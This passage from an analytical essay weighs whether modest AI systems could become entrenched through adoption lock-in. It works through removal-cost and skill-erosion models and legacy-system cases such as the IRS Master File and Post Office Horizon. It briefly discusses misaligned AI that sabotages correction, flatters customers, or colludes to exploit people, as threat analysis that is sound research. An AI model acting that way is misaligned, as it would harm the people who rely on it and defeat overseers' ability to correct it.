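Davidson wasn't persuaded. He asked why, if government AI systems began to bypass the people in office to serve the state, those people wouldn't foresee it and change the systems' goals. Another commenter objected to the royal example because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne to a replacement who accepted far less power. The objection is a good one, and it does even more damage to the argument about modest systems, which can't threaten anyone with a revolution. The example still shows that people can keep a formal right after losing any ability to use it.

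The economist Tyler Cowen raised a shorter version of the ownership argument. He expected AI to be fairly decentralized, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances, and he doubted that AI systems would collude against people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cowen and replies that no collusion is necessary, because owners who insist on making their own decisions will lose to owners who let their AI systems act freely. People would still own the systems for a time, but they would be less and less involved in what the systems did.

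Tax proposals have the same timing problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, suggests that taxes might distort AI systems' behavior less than people's, since an AI may have no clear sense of leisure. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment to political remedies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that legislators must pass it early, while governments still depend on workers' taxes and have a reason to care what workers want.

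Most of this exchange concerns AI that could replace people almost everywhere, and a claims model owns no capital for anyone to tax. But one of Davidson's points applies directly to modest systems. He says the distinctive version of gradual disempowerment needs AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and he suspects this condition is unstable. Sufficiently aligned systems would help people correct the remaining faults, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage that work, which is the familiar problem of power-seeking AI. The entrenchment argument is mostly about systems in between. Davidson allows that these might persist if customers preferred flattering products and companies found it awkward to look for the harm. After working through such a story, he called it coherent and more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't think it likely.

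### What each side predicts

Both sides can explain why useful AI systems would spread and stay in place. Their predictions differ mainly for systems with serious faults.

| Stage | If people integrate only what serves them | If adoption can entrench a modest system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Poorly controlled systems fail their trials or lose to better rivals, and high-stakes work adopts AI last | Systems get in by scoring well on what the buyer measures, including some that harm other people |
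| Expansion of access | Access follows tested performance on the task in question and shrinks after bad results | Access follows convenience, habit and what competitors do, and seldom shrinks |
| Removal | Adopters who learn of a serious fault soon remove the system, even after deep integration | The deeper the integration, the longer adopters keep a system they know to be faulty |
| Replacement | A rival product or human staff take over without the fault | The replacement has the same fault, or the adopter goes back to the old system |

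To track entry, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly organizations adopt AI for consequential tasks. In 2025 they had seen no examples of rapid adoption there. For access, the most useful records would show whether an organization tested a system on the new task before extending its permissions, and whether it ever took permissions away. A count of people who have tried a chatbot would be very little help in measuring either.

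Removal is the hardest stage to interpret because some outcomes fit both accounts. Both predict that adopters will drop failed pilots, and a sound system that lasts for twenty years may simply be good. The informative cases are those in which an adopter learned of a serious fault after building a system deeply into its operations. If adopters usually remove such systems within weeks or months, the objection holds, however much they complain about the cost. If they usually patch the system, excuse it or wait, their reason for keeping it matters. Keeping it because of a penalty clause in the contract would show the vendor's leverage. Adopters may also keep it because, even with its faults, it does better than the caseworkers did, which is consistent with the objection. The entrenchment argument needs examples of systems that adopters keep even though they wouldn't buy them again.

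## Mathematical models of adopting AI and going back

A simple rule shows when an adopter will keep a system that it wouldn't buy again. Suppose the benefits office discovers that its claims system does harm. Let *H* be the harm per year, counting only harm that the office suffers or cares about. *B* is the yearly benefit of having the system instead of caseworkers, *T* is the number of years the office looks ahead, and *R* is the removal cost. The office keeps the system while

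$$H \times T < B \times T + R$$

Dividing both sides by *T* shows that the office tolerates harm of up to *B* + *R*/*T* a year.

Suppose the system saves $2 million a year and the office plans two years ahead. In the first few months, the experienced caseworkers still work there and removal would cost only $0.3 million, so the office tolerates harm of up to $2.15 million a year. Some years later, removal would cost $9 million because the office would have to hire and train new caseworkers and rewrite the payment programs, so it tolerates up to $6.5 million a year. The office now accepts three times as much harm from the system, even though the system is no more capable than before. There is still a cap, as the objection predicts, because the office would pay for removal if the harm reached $7 million a year.

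If installation cost $1 million, an office that knew about the harm beforehand would buy the system only if the harm came to less than $1.5 million a year. It would therefore reject a system that does $5 million of harm a year, but it would keep that system if it discovered the fault after the caseworkers had gone. So even if people knowingly integrate only what serves them, as the objection claims, they may keep a system after learning that it does not.

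How much protection the $9 million gives the system depends on the circumstances:

| Circumstances once removal costs 9 million | Harm tolerated per year, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| As above | 6.5 |
| The director cares only about the coming year | 11 |
| The office looks ten years ahead | 2.9 |
| The vendor raises its price by 3 million a year | 3.5 |
| A sound rival product does the same job and costs 0.3 million to connect | 0.15 |

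The horizon matters because the office pays for removal once but avoids the harm every year afterward. Short horizons also encourage offices to run up the removal cost in the first place. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) describe workers who end up worse off over a lifetime than if they had never had AI. This happens because whoever decides how much AI they use has a shorter horizon than the workers do or ignores what their skills are worth to them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the idea to whole organizations, where the manager collects the savings on wages and the organization later pays to rebuild what it has lost. At managers' discount rate, the savings exceeded the measurable cost more than tenfold in every version without apprenticeships, so the decision is correct by the manager's own accounts.

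The price rise shows that a vendor using its leverage can make an office more likely to replace a faulty system. Because of the removal cost, the office would bear up to $4.5 million a year in extra costs rather than leave, and every dollar of that the vendor takes as profit reduces the harm the office will tolerate from the fault. When a sound rival is on sale, the office gets the benefit of automation from either product, so only the cost of switching protects the faulty one. If the rival had the same fault, the cap would go back up to $6.5 million.

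If only a quarter of the harm to claimants reaches the office, a cap of $6.5 million allows $26 million of total harm.

### Lock-in before AI

Economists developed two accounts of lock-in in the 1980s, and recent models of AI adoption draw on both. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* models people choosing between two technologies one at a time, in random order. Some naturally prefer the first and some the second, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose those who prefer the second value it at 10 and the first at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Once the first is more than 20 adopters ahead, they choose it too, and so does everyone after them. The chance order of the first few arrivals can therefore determine which technology everyone ends up adopting, possibly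 the one that is worse in the long run.

Arthur's adopters choose once and never reconsider, so his model explains why people enter an arrangement but not why they stay. Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) covers customers who have already bought. To switch, they may have to pay to close one account and open another, learn to use a different product, or give up a loyalty discount. Two products that were interchangeable before the first purchase therefore no longer are afterward. In this theory, sellers have all the leverage. They can charge existing customers more, and they compete hard for customers early on because existing customers are valuable.

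### When skills fade with use

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a different switching cost. Starting to use AI costs nothing, but people lose their skills while they use it, so they pay when they try to stop. Each person in the model works either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns their own skill, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. Someone working with AI earns

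$$\pi_A = b - cx$$

where *b* is the value of AI-assisted work, *x* is the share of people using AI, and *c* is how much that work loses in value as more people produce similar things. Lambiotte first sets *c* to zero. Skill rises toward 1 in people who work alone and falls toward 0 in people who use AI:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \lambda_H (1 - s) \ \text{without AI}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = -\lambda_A s \ \text{with AI}$$

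Each person occasionally looks at a randomly chosen peer and may copy them. At Lambiotte's imitation strength, the chance of copying is 50 percent if the peer earns the same and 70 percent if the peer earns 0.5 more. People see what the peer earns, not what they would earn by switching. An AI user who copies an expert and starts working without AI earns what a beginner earns.

The other important quantity is ρ, the ratio of how long a choice lasts to how long skills take to adjust. If people reconsider once a week and often switch, a choice lasts about two weeks, and if skills take about five weeks to adjust, ρ is 0.4. When ρ is small, people switch before their skills have changed much, whereas a large ρ means they keep a choice long enough to become experts or to forget nearly everything.

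In a population of experts, each expert earns 1 and a lone AI user earns *b*. AI therefore spreads only if *b* is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. This result is consistent with the objection.

Going back is harder because somebody who gives up AI in a population that relies on it starts with almost no skill. Lambiotte calls this person a holdout. The holdout improves with practice and becomes more attractive to copy, but may also copy an AI user and return to AI. Anyone the holdout converts also starts with almost no skill. Working without AI spreads only if each holdout converts more than one person, on average, before returning to AI. Lambiotte shows that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, is greater than the value of AI-assisted work.

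The population therefore returns only if *b* falls below about 0.32 at ρ = 0.4, or below about 0.49 at ρ = 0.8. In simulations, Lambiotte placed 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 AI users. At ρ = 0.4, the holdouts' chance of winning over the others disappeared as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34, as the calculation predicts.

Between the two thresholds, neither experts nor AI users switch. If AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, experts will refuse it, but people who already rely on it will keep using it, even though all of them could earn 1 if they relearned the job. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1. Skill loss lowers the threshold for giving up AI but leaves the threshold for adopting it at 1.

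The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold, because experts have forgotten nothing and a holdout starts from zero however quickly the skill disappeared. Faster relearning raises the return threshold, because a faster learner gets further before giving up. Cutting relearning time from five weeks to two and a half doubles ρ and raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does affect how easily a mixed population tips. With *b* at 0.6, the tipping point is at 71 percent of people using AI if they forget half as fast as they learn, and at 48 percent if they forget twice as fast. Lambiotte concludes that training people who return to independent work would make going back easier, whereas tools that keep users mentally engaged would mostly delay the lock-in.

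Average skill poorly predicts whether a population can go back to working without AI. Lambiotte modeled several populations that started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some returned to independent work, while others ended up relying on AI completely. The skill of people who still worked alone had about three times as much influence as the skill of AI users, because it was visible in their results and wasn't fading. For the benefits office, this suggests keeping a small unit that decides some claims by hand, rather than relying on what the staff who supervise the AI remember.

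These thresholds assume that people give up easily. When payoffs have little influence on imitation, the return threshold is roughly ρ/(1+ρ). If people stuck with a choice for a year and could relearn the job in five weeks, ρ would be about 10, and they would go back as soon as AI-assisted work was worth less than 0.91. An office can make its staff stick with a choice by ordering twenty of them to decide claims by hand until they are good at it. In this model, lock-in is strongest among people who are free to give up every week, such as students or freelancers. A determined employer could overcome much of it, but would still have to pay for the months of poor work, which is the removal cost again.

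### How long a temporary advantage has to last

Lambiotte tested whether a vendor could have a permanent effect by selling its product cheaply for a while. In the test, people choose at random 2 percent of the times they reconsider, so a few people always use AI and a few never do. This brings the thresholds closer together, to 0.82 for adopting AI and 0.48 for giving it up. Experts now start adopting AI that is somewhat worse than they are, partly because people who have tried it come back with weaker skills, which makes independent work look less rewarding than it is. So the objection doesn't fully hold even for initial adoption.

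The population starts with AI-assisted work worth 0.6 and few people using it. The value then jumps to 1.2 for a limited time and falls back to 0.6, and the run continues for another 400 weeks, or nearly eight years (counting one reconsideration per week). When the jump lasted 15 weeks, none of the 20 simulated populations was still relying on AI at the end of the run. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30 percent of them were, and when it lasted 17 weeks, all of them were. An advantage lasting about four months was enough to make people rely on AI they would otherwise have rejected.

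The critical time depends on how quickly people forget. It was 37 weeks when skills faded at a quarter of the original speed, and 11 weeks at four times the original speed. Klemperer's theory predicts that sellers will compete hard for early customers. Lambiotte's model has no sellers, but this result gives them another reason to do so.

Lambiotte did not fit any of these numbers to data. Everyone in the model is identical and equally likely to meet everyone else, and nobody plans ahead. The two thresholds stay apart under other rules of imitation, but their positions change. They also move closer together if the AI works better for skilled users. In one version, the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.05 when AI-assisted work gained 0.4 for each unit of the user's skill. This assumption would be more realistic for a caseworker who edits the system's drafts than for one who forwards them.

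### Can people relearn what they have lost?

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) published a very similar model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, a month before Lambiotte's. It also has two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and the other with much AI use and low skill. In a simplified version that gives everybody the average skill, people adopt AI when its value rises past about 0.93 and give it up only when it falls below about 0.33. When skill varies from person to person and choices last about as long as skills take to adjust, the thresholds are 0.96 and 0.79. Most of the lock-in disappears because the people who still work alone keep their skills, so working alone continues to look worthwhile to them. However, the population splits into experts and people who can hardly do the job.

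Frigerio and colleagues also let AI users keep some skill however long they use AI, and the low return thresholds depend heavily on how much they keep. At ρ = 0.4, leaving out the loss of originality and random switching, their formula gives a return threshold of about 0.29 if people lose all their skill and about 0.86 if they lose only a fifth. Studies of doctors have measured partial losses, not total ones, at least over the months they covered. An office whose staff have become a fifth worse at judging claims can go back quite easily, but if it has replaced them with people who never learned to judge claims, its return threshold is much closer to Lambiotte's zero.

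When AI tools make everyone's work alike, that work loses value where originality matters, which discourages adoption. Frigerio and colleagues find that more varied AI output weakens this effect. In one example, the threshold for giving AI up fell from 0.79 to 0.65, while the threshold for adopting it barely moved. Originality isn't rewarded in benefits decisions, so this effect wouldn't discourage adoption in a claims system.

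Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are much more pessimistic about relearning. They track a society's capability, *H* (no longer the harm from the removal rule), and the share of work it delegates to AI, *D*:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting. Learning depends on the capability that people already have, so a society with almost none learns almost nothing at first. The small number ε, set at 0.01, keeps relearning possible, but only barely. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people, and also through peer pressure. This model disagrees with Lambiotte's mainly about the least skilled people, who improve very slowly here but fastest in Lambiotte's equation.

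In simulations by Park and colleagues, people kept more than 80 percent of full capability as long as the AI's capability was below 0.80 of an expert's. They kept 59 percent when it was 0.85, 16 percent when it was 0.90 and under 5 percent when it was 0.95. So a system can displace experts' skills without outperforming them. The fall is steepest near 0.85, although in the equations without random variation, the state in which people do their own work disappears only when the AI's capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues used benchmark scores to put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023. If the threshold is real, professions that delegate heavily should have been losing capability for some time. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis from the model rather than an established fact, and say that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the predicted collapse.

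Park and colleagues also claim that recovery from complete dependence would take a time proportional to 1/(αε), which is 100/α with their value of ε, and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. Their equation doesn't support the 100/α figure. With the AI gone and *D* at zero, capability grows slowly at first but then speeds up, because each gain makes the next one easier. Solving the equation shows that capability returns to half its full level in about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of the time they claim. Whether that means years or centuries depends on α, the speed of learning, which they estimated only from national mathematics scores in 15 countries. Those scores are weak evidence about how long an adult needs to relearn casework.

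Their assumption may suit institutions better than individuals. A caseworker who has forgotten the rules can study them, but an office with no experienced caseworkers has nobody to teach the new ones. Park and colleagues suggest keeping training programs, documentation and apprenticeships for this reason. They also find that, with the AI at 0.90, making it unavailable a quarter of the time raised lasting capability from 0.127 to 0.346. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised it from 0.159 to 0.305. Both measures would also lower the cost of removing the AI, though an office that bought the system to save money would have to give up some of the savings.

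*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI use as an infection. In the model, people move between not using language models, using them, and depending on them persistently. Past a critical point, a small increase in use shifts the population into dependence. The paper suggests slowing the spread and making it easier to stop.

### Unchecked delegation and partial adoption

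People may also be unable to go back because each of them does better by delegating, even if they have all kept their skills. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes five ways of using AI, from treating its output as something to argue with to accepting it with little or no checking. The choice between checking and not checking becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but each person gets ahead by skipping it, whatever the others do. Hila writes the payoff from adopting AI as

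$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r n_A$$

where *n* is the number of adopters, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from working the same way as others. Quality eventually falls as more people adopt, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. Suppose effort is 1, quality falls from 10 to 6 as everybody adopts, and the gain from working alike rises from 0 to 5. Each adopter's payoff goes up from 10 to 11 while the work gets 40 percent worse.

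Hila presents this as a correction to Arthur, but reverses Arthur's argument, in which increasing returns cause lock-in. Letting quality fall with adoption is still a useful addition, because it allows a bad arrangement to keep attracting people. Hila gives no measured values for this effect, and accepts that the arrangement could collapse once undetected errors pile up.

A prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy from skill loss. Retraining caseworkers would help a population stuck between Lambiotte's thresholds, but in Hila's dilemma the retrained caseworkers would soon stop checking again, because they would still have an incentive to skip the checks. The remedy there is to change the incentives through audits, penalties and disclosure rules. This fits the reply that regulators can require everybody to monitor at once.

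*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that hospitals will never integrate AI deeply enough. Its main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can reject it, use it to save time on paperwork, or reorganize the whole clinic around it to see more patients. Reorganizing brings large benefits only if enough colleagues do it too. A doctor who does it alone has to work against the old booking system, staff who treat the new schedule as an exception, and colleagues who disapprove.

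Suppose reorganizing takes a doctor five more hours a month than using the tool only for notes, and directly saves two fewer hours. It is then worthwhile only if the doctor's share of the clinic-wide gains is more than seven hours a month. If few colleagues reorganize, there are hardly any gains to share. The population therefore has two stable states: either everybody reorganizes or everybody uses the tool only for notes. The second is more likely if doctors distrust the hospital, which may promise to share the gains and then keep them, and is more tempted to do so when the gains are larger.

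Ercole's model partly supports the objection, because deep integration is hard to achieve even when it would be useful. It also suggests that going back could be hard. Once enough doctors reorganize, the new way of working starts to get easier and never gets harder again, because the clinic forgets its old routines. Ercole counts this as progress, since even a failed attempt makes the next one easier, provided the doctors' trust doesn't wear out first. But the clinic also loses the routines it would need if the note-taking software later proved unsafe. A clinic that had followed the advice to adopt the software team by team, with extra support during the changeover, would then have more to relearn than one that used it only for notes. Ercole assumes that the change is permanent rather than deriving it, so the model isn't evidence that clinics really forget in this way.

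### Hiring, rival products and the system's aims

Most of these models describe people who choose for themselves and can't hire anybody. An office, however, could recruit skilled caseworkers trained elsewhere. This would get around Lambiotte's low return threshold, which exists because every holdout starts with no skill. Recruiting would work for the first office that went back, but much less well if every office in the country had stopped training caseworkers at about the same time.

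*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how far to keep its workers involved as AI improves. Keeping a less skilled worker involved lowers output now but raises the worker's skill later. The most a worker can learn in one period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works, because workers learn little from an AI that never works and get little practice with one that never fails. A worker paired with an AI that works 95 percent of the time therefore learns at most about a fifth as fast as one whose AI works half the time. The firm also has to consider that workers may take their improved skills to another employer. An employer can thus maintain a human fallback, but has less reason to as the AI improves.

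A firm may keep using AI because it still prefers it, not because it is locked in. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) derives a form of irreversibility that needs almost no switching costs. If AI becomes cheaper than a worker for some task, after allowing for risk, and its cost never rises while the worker's stays the same, the firm has no reason to go back. From outside, this looks the same as being trapped, but the firm would buy the system again. Lambiotte's model can represent the same case as a value of *b* that stays above 1. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the AI compares with well-trained people, and an office that no longer employs any can't easily find out.

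These models of skill loss contain only one kind of AI, so they can show function dependence but not dependence on a particular product. In Lambiotte's model, AI users are stuck with AI when *b* is below 1, but the equations don't prevent them from switching vendors.

Most of these models also give the AI system no aims. Lambiotte's represents it only as the number *b*. *Parasitic Masquerade* (2026) comes closer to giving it aims, with machines that either benefit people or exploit them, sometimes by colluding. Both outcomes can be stable under identical conditions, and the exploitation can look like productive learning. In Lambiotte's model, misalignment could matter only by changing what people earn from using the system. If a misaligned system harmed others without affecting its users' earnings, *b* wouldn't change and nobody in the model would have a reason to stop using it.

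If the fault did reduce what users earned, the distance between the thresholds would measure how far the system could decline before they abandoned it. Experts might adopt a system worth 1.1 and, once they had lost their skills, keep it until it was worth less than 0.32. They could therefore tolerate much conduct that they would have refused at the start. This assumes that no rival product is available. If their system fell to 0.4 and a rival were worth 0.5, they could switch without first relearning their old skills.

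## Older computer systems that institutions could not remove

Governments still run some computer programs that they have been trying to replace for decades. These programs have no intelligence or aims, so anything that makes them hard to remove comes from the people and institutions around them. Their history is therefore a test of whether integration labor alone can entrench a system.

### Decades-old systems in the US government

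The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the old systems they most needed to modernize. The agencies named 69, and GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) identifies the 11 in greatest need. These are 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight use outdated programming languages, such as COBOL, which dates from around 1960, and assembly language, in which programmers write the processor's instructions one at a time. Seven have known security weaknesses. GAO didn't publish the systems' names, but Kevin Walsh, a GAO director for information technology and cybersecurity, said in the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that they do things like process taxes and control dams.

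In 2019, GAO had made a similar list of ten systems, which together cost about $337 million a year to run (*A Look at the Federal Government's Aging Computer Systems*, 2019). By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of them. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025) reports that the health department expected to need another decade to modernize its system, and that the Department of Homeland Security had no completion date.

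There has been some progress since, mostly plans. GAO asked Congress to make agencies write proper modernization plans, but Congress hadn't done so as of February 2026. In April, House members introduced a bill that would require an inventory of old systems and five-year plans for dealing with them, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026). A federal fund had also put about $1.03 billion into 68 modernization projects by June 2025. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found that 24 of these were expected to save a total of $1.06 billion, but only 11 had saved anything so far, for a total of $13.5 million. A manager who looks only a year or two ahead would see mostly costs.

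These lists show that an agency can identify a system as urgently needing replacement and still be running it six years later. They can't be used to estimate how often software becomes entrenched, because GAO looked for the worst cases. An old payroll program that an agency switched off in 2012, for example, would appear on neither list.

### The tax service's Individual Master File

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the accounts of individual American taxpayers in a system called the Individual Master File. Nextgov's *The IRS System Processing Your Taxes is Almost 60 Years Old* (2018) traces it to a 1960 plan to install computers in Martinsburg, West Virginia. The IRS cancelled its first attempt at a replacement in 2009 and started a second that year. By September 2024 it had spent $2 billion on the second, according to a GAO audit, *Information Technology* (2025).

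The expected completion date kept changing. Some dates below are for the whole system, and others are for the two core programs that post returns and payments to each account and calculate what is owed.

| When | What the IRS expected |
|---|---|
| 2018 | To retire the two core programs in 2022 |
| About 2020 | To finish converting and testing them in 2024 |
| 2021 | To replace the whole system by 2030 |
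| January 2023 | No date, because it had suspended two essential projects and reassigned their staff |
| September 2024 | To switch over the core programs in January 2025 and finish everything in fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | No date, because it had paused all its modernization programs |

The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that the replacement for the Master File's core programs has run in production since mid-2025, while engineers are still converting other parts of the system. So the Master File could be removed, but replacing its core took about sixteen years from the start of the second attempt.

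One reason was that the rules existed mainly in the code. The core contained about 200,000 lines of assembly language. According to Federal News Network, teams that included returning retirees went through it block by block, working out what each part did and writing down the rule. Jian Wang, an IRS manager, had invented a tool that could automatically translate the code into Java, a modern language, and he thought 15 people could finish the job in two years. The IRS patented the method but never used it. The translated program would have worked, but it would have looked so much like the original that an ordinary Java programmer couldn't have understood it. Nobody could have maintained it, whereas a few people could still maintain the original.

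The Master File was also hard to replace because other programs relied on it. GAO found that virtually every IRS application depends on its output, directly or indirectly, so the new code had to produce the same output as the old. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), describes how testers ran both versions and sorted the mismatches. Some came from errors in the new code, but others came from faulty logic or inconsistent data in the old system that had caused no trouble in production. Testers could let a difference stand only after checking that it wouldn't disrupt the programs that used the output.

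The IRS was also running out of people who understood the code. It told Nextgov that its developers were retiring and that the risk of failure grew every year. The same few people had to update the old system for each year's tax changes and explain it to the people building its replacement. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* adds that the IRS recently lost 23 percent of its technology staff.

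Finally, the IRS never had a good time to switch. John Koskinen, a former head of the agency, warned that a failure in filing season could affect more than 100 million people waiting for refunds. The IRS had planned to begin running the old and new core programs side by side only after the new ones had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. When it became clear that the new programs would not meet this requirement by the deadline, the chief information officer approved starting anyway and fixing defects along the way. The trial was to run from April to December 2024, so it would miss the busiest part of the year. The IRS also had to keep the old programs ready as a fallback, and estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

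Many of the individual delays were reasonable. Koskinen said that work had stalled partly because the IRS moved resources to fighting identity theft, which cut the number of victims by two thirds. Delaying the replacement by a year for that purpose was probably right, and each further delay could usually be justified in the same way.

The upfront cost of replacement may make delay tempting even when replacement would save money in the end. The National Taxpayers Union identifies one of GAO's unnamed systems as the Business Master File, which does the same job for businesses and costs $332 million a year to run. An independent assessment in 2024 estimated that modernizing it would cost $1.25 billion, more than twice the IRS's own estimate. That is less than four years of running costs, although the new system would cost money to run too. Under the removal rule, an agency might well replace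 the system if it planned ten years ahead, but would not if it planned for a single budget year.

Paying for a new system doesn't necessarily get rid of the old one. In 2015 the IRS began building a single system to replace the many it used for managing cases, and by September 2024 it had spent $634 million. TIGTA's *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025) reports that the IRS had decommissioned none of the old systems, though the IRS's investment plan lists one retired tool among its achievements for fiscal year 2025.

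The Master File is strong evidence for the second premise of the entrenchment argument, that changes around a system make it harder to remove. It is much weaker evidence against the objection that people keep only what serves them, because it did serve the IRS. It processed returns reliably, and the IRS complained that it was inflexible and risky to depend on, not that it treated taxpayers wrongly. The IRS wouldn't choose to build it today, but a sensible agency could have preferred it to a rushed replacement.

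Modern AI may make this kind of entrenchment less severe. The IRS has already used AI tools to improve some of its new Java code, and AI could also help recover rules from old code. It can do less to shorten testing, because the IRS has to wait for a filing season to find out whether the new system can handle one.

### Horizon and the British Post Office

Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, is a harder test because it did serious harm. The Post Office signed the contract for it in July 1999 with the company that is now Fujitsu Services. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to use it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally required the subpostmaster to cover it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

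Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. One bug, named after a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, could stop a terminal from reading what another terminal in the same branch had recorded, so that a single transfer entered the accounts twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that the problem had been around for years. In December 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

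Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarizes the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. In that volume, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams was also satisfied that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports. The rest of the report, which will cover exactly what executives knew and when, was due no earlier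 than September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

Horizon served the Post Office, which chose to adopt it, at the expense of subpostmasters, who used it every day but had no say in whether to keep it. The Post Office got a single set of accounts for a national network, along with money from subpostmasters to cover shortfalls that were sometimes imaginary. Fujitsu got a long contract. The objection therefore fits these years fairly well as a claim about adopters, but it gives no reassurance that harmful systems don't last.

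The difficulty of removing Horizon doesn't explain why the Post Office's prosecutions went on for so long. The Post Office could have kept Horizon in every branch and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft. It would have had to write off some losses and admit that the system made mistakes, but it wouldn't have needed a new one. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to disclose known bugs. Prosecutions based on Horizon tailed off soon afterward, though the Post Office kept using the software.

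The difficulty of removing Horizon explains much more of what has happened since the 2019 judgment. The Post Office has wanted to leave Horizon but has repeatedly failed to. In a 2021 procurement notice, it extended the contract to March 2024, with an option for another year, and set up a process for getting access to the Fujitsu intellectual property it needed in order to leave. In another notice, it admitted that delays to its in-house replacement had made it impossible to change over in time, and allowed an estimated £21 million for upgrades to the old technology. It then abandoned the in-house project and, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*, went to outside suppliers in a procurement worth £492 million.

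The present contract runs to March 31, 2027, and the Post Office has warned that it may need another 6 to 12 months. Sledge (2025), in *'Sums this country up'*, put the price of the latest one-year extension at £41 million. The Post Office signed the last of the replacement contracts in 2026, but according to its *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, it was still working out the timetable and nothing would change in branches immediately. Under the arrangement described in the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, the consulting firm Accenture will meanwhile take over running Horizon from Fujitsu. The Post Office will still depend on Horizon after Fujitsu stops running it, which makes this an unusually clear case of dependence on a system rather than on its vendor.

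The High Court judge found the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 far more robust than the earlier ones, so it would be unfair to conclude that the Post Office has knowingly kept running the software that ruined people. An adopter that keeps a repaired system while it looks for a better one isn't acting against its own interests. The Post Office's continued use of Horizon since 2019 therefore shows that the system is entrenched, but it doesn't show that the system's worst faults are entrenched too.

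The harm eventually reached the Post Office, which had adopted the system, and its owner, the British government. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair reports payments of over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people. That is more than twice the value of the procurement for a replacement system, but most of the money was paid long after the decisions that caused the harm, and much of it came from taxpayers.

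### Two systems that governments stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme ended much sooner. Starting in 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the result with what they had reported earning each fortnight while on benefits. Someone who was out of work and on benefits for half the year, and truthfully reported earning nothing, might then earn A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were on benefits. The government demanded money back unless people could show otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

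The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way didn't comply with the law. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so the scheme carried on. When one woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero. A second woman, Deanna Amato, persisted with her case, and in November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that her debt was unlawful. It later promised to refund A$721 million.

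Michigan's unemployment agency ended a similar practice even faster. In October 2013 it introduced software called MiDAS, which checked claims for discrepancies and could find people guilty of fraud without staff review. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a missing reply as evidence against them. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. The agency stopped these fully automatic findings in 2015, while a federal lawsuit was under way, but kept using MiDAS for other work. It later reviewed about 22,000 of the findings and found that 93 percent were wrong.

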